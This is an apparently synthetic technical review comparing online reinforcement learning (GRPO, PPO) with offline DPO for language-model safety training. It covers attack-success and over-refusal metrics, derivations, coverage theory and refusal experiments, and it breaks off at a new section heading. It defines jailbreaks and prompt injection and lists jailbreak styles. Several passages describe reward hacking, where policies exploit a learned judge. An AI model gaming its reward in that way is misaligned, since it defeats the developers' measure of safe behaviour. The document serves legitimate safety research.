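# Online reinforcement learning and offline preference optimisation for the safety training of language models

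## Safety training with fixed and with fresh data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Skill at prediction does not make a model safe, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls it "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Developers therefore follow pretraining with further stages. In safety training, they teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When the model works as an agent that reads web pages or emails for a user, they also teach it to ignore instructions that outsiders have planted in them.

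Developers can train a model for safety with fixed or fresh data. In offline preference optimisation, they collect pairs of answers before training begins, mark one answer in each pair as better, and train the model on that fixed set. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In online reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers prompts during training, a judge (a model that scores answers in place of a person) scores them immediately, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call DPO and GRPO the standard methods for this stage of training.

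The difference matters for safety because attackers change their methods. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses eight methods, including translation into less common languages, fictional framing, persuasion and automated search for odd character strings. A prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Either attack is adaptive when the attacker adjusts it to a particular defended model by trial and error. A set of compared answers collected last spring contains no example of a trick invented this week. Fresh data might contain one, but deciding which part of the data has to be fresh is harder than the terms "online" and "offline" suggest.

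### How testers score a model

Testers measure attack success, over-refusal and general ability together, because a model can do well on any one of them without being both safe and useful.

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. If a tester sends a model 50 disguised requests for help with cheating in an exam, and the model complies with ten, the rate is 20%. Many studies allow several attempts at each request and count a success if any attempt works. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ answers to each, the rate is then

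$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge finds at least one of up to } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ harmful}\big].$$

An attack's measured success rate therefore depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds in 1% of single attempts succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 attempts, though the model has become no weaker. The formula does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who learns from failed attempts.

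The judge matters as much, because some studies count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, including a reply that only translates the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. In medicine, they note, nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing a one-attempt rate from one paper with a best-of-many rate from another is about as unsound.

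Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and gets an apology and a refusal. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Safety training can easily lead to over-refusal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a flat "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on hostile prompts. To get that score, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which they expect to be easier to learn than being helpful.

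General ability covers everything else the model could do before safety training. A model that translated a French sentence correctly before the training should still do so afterwards. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call losses of general ability an "alignment tax". Testers look for these losses with standard sets of exam questions, trivia, reading comprehension and programming problems.

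### The objective that DPO and online RL share

Researchers treat the model in training as a policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. A reward $r(x,y)$ expresses how good an answer is. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

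$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

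The penalty is used because the reward is an estimate, usually from a reward model that developers have trained on human comparisons. Such a model is reliable for answers like those it has seen and much less so for others. A policy under strong pressure to score well can find answers that score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model can score reliably, and it also preserves some variety among them.

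The objective has no separate safety term, so safety has to enter through the reward $r$. This is awkward because the most helpful answer to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, a problem central to *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer, so that $r$ becomes $r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)$, where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Another is to maximise helpfulness under a hard constraint that no answer exceed a certain level of harm. Under mild assumptions, the two have the same optimum as $C$ grows without limit.

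### From the objective to the DPO loss

The objective has an exact solution, and DPO comes straight out of it. The derivation is due to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

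Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

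Suppose that the reference model complies with a jailbreak 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and that refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0. The optimal policy then refuses about 45% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

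The formula is no use directly, since nobody can sum over all possible texts to get $Z(x)$. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that a person shown two answers prefers one to the other with a probability that depends only on the difference between their rewards:

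$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance each way, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because only the difference counts, the troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. What remains contains only policies. The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as better (the chosen answer, $y_w$) and one as worse (the rejected answer, $y_l$). Let $g(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference model does. Fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood then means minimising

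$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Each training step computes the probabilities of two existing answers under the policy and the reference model, then adjusts the policy. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly get the most weight, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. The loss depends only on the gap in $g$ between the two answers, so it does not determine their absolute probabilities.

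Safety can enter training through the data or the loss. In ordinary preference data, the label marks the more helpful answer, which may be the harmful one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues start from pairs in which each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe. They swap the two answers if the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. SafeDPO adds the term $C(s_w-s_l)$ inside $\sigma$, so that a safe answer has to beat an unsafe one by a wider margin before the loss on the pair becomes small. They show that this term follows from the reward with the safety penalty, by the same algebra as above.

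### One step of GRPO

GRPO optimises the reward directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO for mathematical problems, but the same method works for safety training if the prompts include attacks and the judge scores harm.

The step begins with one prompt, to which the policy writes a group of $G$ answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the large number: a score has meaning in GRPO only relative to the other answers in its group. A reward model or a fixed rule then gives each answer a score $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

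$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a judge scores four answers to a jailbreak, giving the one refusal a 1 and the three compliant answers a 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The refusal then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each compliant answer has one of about −0.6. If all four answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the judge's scores would have no effect in that step. Online DPO has a similar limit because it cannot form a pair from answers of equal quality.

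Finally the policy changes so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the answers. The ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and moves up as an answer becomes more likely. Clipping removes the incentive to push it beyond a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side, so a single batch of lucky or badly judged answers cannot drag the policy far. Then the algorithm discards the group, and the updated policy writes new answers.

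GRPO is derived from an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network of similar size, the value model, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward for each word fragment, while GRPO includes the penalty in the loss.

DPO and GRPO pursue the same objective on paper, but the KL penalty varies a good deal in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a model to reason at length before it answers, set $\beta$ at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy stayed close to a moving reference. *AgentMath* (2025) follows a recent recipe that omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. A comparison between a GRPO run and a DPO run may therefore also reflect the difference between a strong KL penalty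 and none.

### Three choices behind "online" and "offline"

Comparing GRPO with offline DPO means comparing two bundles of choices rather than just two algorithms. Whoever sets up a training run chooses the loss, the source of the answers, and the source and speed of the feedback. Song similarly separates the optimisation algorithm from how answers are produced, how they are evaluated, and the form in which the optimiser receives the evaluation.

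The loss is the formula that turns judgements of answers into updates to the model. It can be DPO's loss, which compares two answers, or a reward-based RL loss such as GRPO's or PPO's. The DPO loss works on any preference pair, whoever wrote the answers. They can be fixed before training, or a copy of the policy can rewrite them at intervals, or the current policy can write them at every step. Researchers use "on-policy" for answers written by the current version of the model in training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, warn that this differs from the related distinction between offline and online, which concerns whether the data stay fixed. For example, a run that keeps collecting new answers but also reuses old ones is online and partly off-policy.

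Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, show that the loss can be cleanly separated from the source of the answers. They run the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, once on answers from a fixed dataset and once on answers from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the difference between online and offline training as a matter of degree. They vary $s$, the number of updates to the model in training before its weights are copied to the model that generates the answers. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the weights are never copied. They call anything in between semi-online.

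| Method | Loss | Who writes the training answers | Updates between refreshes ($s$) | When the answers get their verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO | The starting model, another model or people | Never refreshed ($\infty$) | Before training |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO | A slightly older copy of the policy | 5 to 100 in the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues | After each refresh |
| Online DPO | DPO | The current policy | 1 | At every step |
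| GRPO | Reward-based RL | The current policy | 1 | At every step |

Papers use "online" more loosely than the table does. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes online DPO in the strict sense: in each round, sampling policies write two answers, the pair receives a preference label, and the model takes one gradient step. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that many methods described as "online" are only partly so, because they gather data in batches after each model update. Bai and colleagues used the word to mean training a new model from scratch in each round.

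The table also omits the source of the feedback, which is the choice that matters most against changing attacks. Its last column shows when a verdict arrives, but not how old the knowledge behind it is. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the judge for the online runs learned from the same preference pairs that the offline runs used directly, and both kinds of run drew their prompts from a fixed set. The online policy therefore got new verdicts on new answers, but all of them derived from old human opinions about old questions. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes another arrangement called online learning, in which an updated policy writes answers in each round and people's actual choices among them become new preference data.

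Safety training has four main sources of feedback. A frozen judge scores the policy's outputs within seconds, by a standard that does not change. An automated attacker, usually a second language model, searches for prompts that break the current policy, which produces both new prompts and new responses to judge. Logs from a deployed product supply observed attacks. Users contribute ratings, complaints and corrections. The last three sources can provide real-time feedback, meaning judgements that reach training within hours or days of the behaviour they concern. A frozen judge does not provide it in any useful sense, however fast it runs, because its standard is fixed. Real-time feedback protects people only after developers have tested and released a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.

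Whether training is online or offline doesn't determine how recent the feedback is. A company could collect yesterday's successful jailbreaks, write good refusals to them, and run offline DPO on the resulting pairs overnight. Another could run GRPO for weeks against a judge whose training ended a year ago. Although only the second company trains online, the first uses more recent feedback, and it is far from obvious that the second would be better prepared for a new kind of attack.

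### From human feedback to reasoning models

The field has alternated between fresh and fixed data since 2022. That year, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Forty contractors wrote example answers for an initial round of training and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to train the policy against the reward model. The ranking and the RL could be repeated indefinitely on new comparisons, though most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet been through RL. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to harmlessness as well. They asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies, and they updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week.

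DPO, introduced in 2023, removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It was useful because new human comparisons were slow and expensive to collect, while public datasets of them were free. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse these datasets. When the model that had written the answers was unavailable, they suggested first training on the chosen answers, so that the reference model would be closer to the one that wrote them. Many developers adopted DPO for its simplicity. Others soon went back to training on fresh answers, first by repeating DPO in rounds and, by 2024, with fully online versions.

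Online RL then returned at scale with reasoning models. A mathematical answer can be checked against the known solution, and a program by running it, so a simple rule can score fresh answers without human comparisons or a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* used GRPO with rewards of this kind, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had been seen to exploit them. No such rule exists for harm, so for safety it used a learned judge, trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. This judge, trained on a fixed set of labels, scored the policy's newest answers to safety prompts, reading the model's reasoning as well as its final reply. *DeepSeek-R1* added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage, after finding that longer training against such rewards may lead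 to reward hacking.

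## What theory says about fixed and fresh data

DPO and online RL start from the same objective, and under strict assumptions they produce the same model. Theorists have also found several ways in which the two differ, and not all of them favour online training.

### Coverage

For a fixed reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the policy's relative probability of the two answers in each pair, so it can leave the probability of other answers unconstrained. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example that has three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which A beats B. If the policy gives A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever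 $b=0$. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has zero loss. If A is a polite refusal, B a curt one and C a harmful answer, that policy usually complies, even though the reference model always refused.

PPO cannot end up with that policy, because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, and the penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach through a reward model are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. DPO training need not find the bad solutions. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

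Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a general condition on the data, called coverage. They take the case in which the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. The data then cover a policy $\pi$ if, for some reasonably small number $C$,

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;C.$$

Global coverage requires this bound for every possible policy. For any answer, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. With $C=1{,}000$, a prompt could have at most 1,000 possible answers, but free text allows vastly more. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

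Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas local coverage is enough for online RL. If the learned reward (for DPO, the reward implied by the log-ratio $g$) has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound uses the global $C$ for DPO and the local $C$, which is never larger, for online RL. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low on every answer the reference model gives, the probabilities of those answers add up to $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%. The other 10% can go to an answer the reference model would never give.

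Online RL avoids this because developers keep a reward model's scores within bounds, for example by clipping them. If every score is between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, and coverage matters only for policies within that distance. DPO's implied reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no such bound. The argument therefore depends on a sufficiently strong KL penalty. With $R=1$, the limit is 20 at $\beta=0.1$ and 2,000 at the 0.001 that *DeepSeek-R1* used. A limit of 2,000 rules out very little, and a run without the penalty has no limit.

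To test the argument, Song and colleagues added online data to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on fixed pairs but also samples fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy, only to measure the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its divergence from the reference model was also lower, at 49 compared with 69. Fresh answers were therefore of some use even without new labels. PPO still did better than HyPO, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may not explain all of PPO's advantage.

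In this theory, the judge can be a reward model trained once on old pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies a more favourable case, in which every new pair gets a new, accurate preference label. Each batch then brings the policy closer to the target, the next batch contains more informative answers, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, on-policy DPO needs about $C\log(1/\epsilon)$ labelled pairs, while any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs about $C/\epsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly $5C$ pairs against $10{,}000C$, ignoring constants. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simplified log-linear policy and batches above a minimum size.

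On-policy DPO keeps the DPO loss, so its advantage here comes entirely from fresh answers with fresh labels. Fixed data can also come from a model other than the starting policy, in which case that model's coverage matters instead of the starting policy's. The same paper also constructs a sampling scheme, computed before training, that lets DPO reach the target in two rounds.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, treat safety as a constraint, maximising helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. Their method first runs DPO on comparisons of helpfulness, then a modified DPO on comparisons of harm, with a multiplier that sets how heavily harm counts. With fixed data, the guarantees on helpfulness and on the threshold both depend on coverage. That dependence disappears if the method collects new comparisons and gives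 a bonus to unfamiliar answers. But because the constraint applies to average harm, a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

### When DPO makes the chosen answer less likely

DPO can also reduce its loss while making the chosen answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Take $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that training brings $g$ from zero to −2 for the chosen answer and to −12 for the rejected one. The gap is 10, so $\beta$ times the gap is 1, and the loss falls by more than half, from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$. But the chosen answer is now $e^2$, or about seven, times less likely. If the two answers began at 60% and 30%, they end at about 8% and almost zero, and all other answers together rise from 10% to 92%.

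When training moves probability from the chosen answers to others, the effect depends on what those others are. Song and colleagues set up an artificial task in which the best answer was missing from the training pairs but shared features with the answers in them. Both DPO and online RL correctly moved probability from the chosen answers to the best one. When the answers shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers, good or bad.

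Razin and colleagues found a harmful case even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

This happens because of how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers), and each word's score is the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector $W$. Training on the pair pushes the text's vector in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. Whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, cancels out of this difference. The score of any third word $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$. As a toy example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for positive or negative meaning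 and the second for some unrelated property: $(-1,1)$ for "No", $(-1,0)$ for "Never" and $(1,2)$ for "Yes". The difference is $(0,1)$. Adding it to the text's vector raises the score of "No" by 1 and leaves "Never" unchanged, as intended, but raises "Yes" by 2.

Longer answers behave similarly. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the vectors that the model computes along the chosen and the rejected answer. From a simplified model of training, Razin and colleagues derive the score

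$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

which is high when the two answers look alike to the model. They trained on subsets of a public preference dataset with different scores, and the higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

Safety data contain many pairs of similar answers. Razin and colleagues took versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B that already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliant answers. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it lowered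 the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

Refusal rates rose instead when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. These pairs tended to set a refusal against a compliant answer. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less.

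The pairs lacked contrast, which explains this result better than stale answers do. Each model had written its own pairs, so the answers were on-policy at the start of training, and DPO did no such damage when the pairs came from a range of other models. Repeated sampling might still have limited the harm, because compliant answers, once common, would have appeared in new pairs and been rejected in favour of refusals.

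### When a group contains no safe answer

Online RL can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out what this means for GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer to a given prompt is safe, and let the judge give 1 to safe answers and 0 to unsafe ones. Since a group with equal scores has no effect, eight harmful answers teach the policy exactly as much as eight safe ones. Only a mixed group is useful, and for $G$ independent answers its probability is

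$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight, this probability is 99% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.05$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. The signal is therefore weakest on the prompts where the policy most needs to change. Groups of 64 would raise the 8% to 47%, but would require generating eight times as much text. In trial runs with reasoning models, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

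The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy handles safely 99% of the time also produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. A 1% failure rate still matters because an attacker can try many times.

In offline DPO, a good refusal in the dataset affects training from the first step, even if the policy would hardly ever have written it. A judge with graded scores only partly helps GRPO when the policy finds no safe answer. The scores break ties, but if all eight answers in a group are harmful, the least harmful one gets the highest advantage, and the policy learns to give it more often.

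Some GRPO runs include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's answers varied so that it continues to explore. If all advantages are zero, only the bonus, with weight $\lambda_H$, and the KL penalty, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, still act on the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that, over a set of harmful answers with equal rewards, these two terms favour

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

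An exponent below 1 brings probabilities closer together. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is one half, and two harmful answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% move to 75% and 25%. The policy's harmful answers become more varied but no less frequent. The trial runs fit this pattern, since on hard prompts the share of harmful answers stayed high while their meanings grew more diverse.

The proof conveniently assumes that the set contains no safe answers. If the policy could reach one safe answer with a probability of 1% and one harmful answer with a probability of 99%, the same formula would raise the safe answer's probability to about 9%, and the next group would be more likely to contain it. Whether the bonus helps or hurts therefore depends on how many safe and harmful answers the policy can reach. The problem of uniform groups is more certain, since it follows from the definition of the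 advantage.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, trains the policy to imitate prewritten safe answers to harmful prompts during the online run. This puts fixed data back into online training, and it reduced harmful answers in their experiments.

### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online training should help. A reward model trained on human comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons. Fresh answers add no such information because the reward model judges them, not a person. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and offline DPO have the same optimum if the reward models and policies can express the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the best policy. This holds regardless of the data's coverage.

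The result is compatible with that of Song and colleagues, who bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied rewards. The two methods then have different sets of possible reward functions, so the equivalence no longer applies.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for versions of RLHF and DPO that allow for wrong labels. The offline version discourages answers that are rare in the data, because it can't learn any more about them. The online version encourages unfamiliar answers, because new labels can correct wrong guesses about them. In the DPO form, the offline penalty becomes a term that raises the probability of answers from a baseline policy, much like the extra term that prevented the drop in refusals.

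In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that models trained online won clearly more often than models trained offline. They trained both to summarise texts, using the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 answers per prompt, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Differences in regularisation could not explain the gap, since both arms used the same kind. If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh answers should have improved the results, but it did not help much.

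Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward model takes fewer comparisons to learn than a complicated policy, and RL then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. If this is right, the online advantage should vanish where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. It disappeared when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a particular human-written one, which a judge can do only if it knows that text.

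How far this applies to safety depends on the kind of answer a developer wants. Recognising a harmful answer is probably easier than writing an answer that is as helpful as safety allows, so online training should have an advantage when the developer wants answers of that kind. A flat refusal is about as easy to write as to recognise, so fresh answers may add little if the model only has to refuse.

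### What the theorems leave to experiment

All the coverage results assume that prompts come from the same fixed distribution in training and in use. A new jailbreak may have had no chance of appearing in training, so none of these guarantees applies to it. A guarantee against attackers who adapt needs a theorem about an equilibrium between attacker and defender.

The theorems also depend on an accurate judge. The fast convergence result for on-policy DPO assumes labels that follow people's true preferences, and the guarantee for online RL assumes a reward model that is accurate on the reference model's answers. Either assumption may fail when an attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge misses it too.

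Theory also cannot give the relative size of these effects in a real network. The GRPO theorem, for instance, treats each prompt separately. In a real model, learning to refuse a plain version of a request may also raise the chance of refusing a disguised version, so $p$ could rise on a hard prompt that had never produced a mixed group. Only training runs can show how much learning carries over in this way. To measure what fresh answers contribute, those runs have to change the source of the answers while keeping the loss and the judge the same.

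## Experiments that vary only the source of the training answers

Another model or a person may have written the answers in a fixed dataset, and the policy may have changed since they were written. The second difference can occur without the first, because a model can write its own training answers once, before training begins, and then learn from them offline. Several experiments keep the prompts and the loss the same and change only who wrote the answers or how old they are. On general tasks, refreshing the answers regularly helps a good deal. In safety training, most of the benefit seems to come from letting the model write the answers itself, and refreshing them adds less.

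### Fresh answers judged by old preferences

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training in 2024, mostly with models of 770 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel four public datasets of paired answers, covering summarisation, helpfulness, general chat and harmlessness. Offline runs trained directly on these pairs. Online runs trained on the policy's own answers, as judged by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. The large model then judged how often each trained policy beat a fixed baseline. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither kind of training could score higher simply by moving the policy further.

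Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, though its lead was smaller on chat and harmlessness. The obvious explanations for the lead mostly failed. To test whether data coverage explained it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, but the shuffled pairs hardly improved on ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers apparently only need to come from roughly the right stage of training.

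Training offline on better answers did not help either. The finished online policies wrote much better answers than the original dataset contained, but a policy trained offline on those answers still had a low win rate, far below that of the policy that wrote them. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. Most of it also remained when the policy was trained only to imitate the better answer in each pair, so a DPO-like loss was not the whole cause. Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

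The offline policies were better at ranking answers, which is what the loss trains them to do, but the online policies wrote better answers. A policy's probabilities imply a ranking of any two answers. Offline policies learned to rank 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at or below 50%. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen answers, was worst in the offline runs, and it allows a policy to rank answers correctly without writing better ones. An online policy trains only on answers it is currently likely to give, so each correction directly affects what it writes next.

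### How often the answers need refreshing

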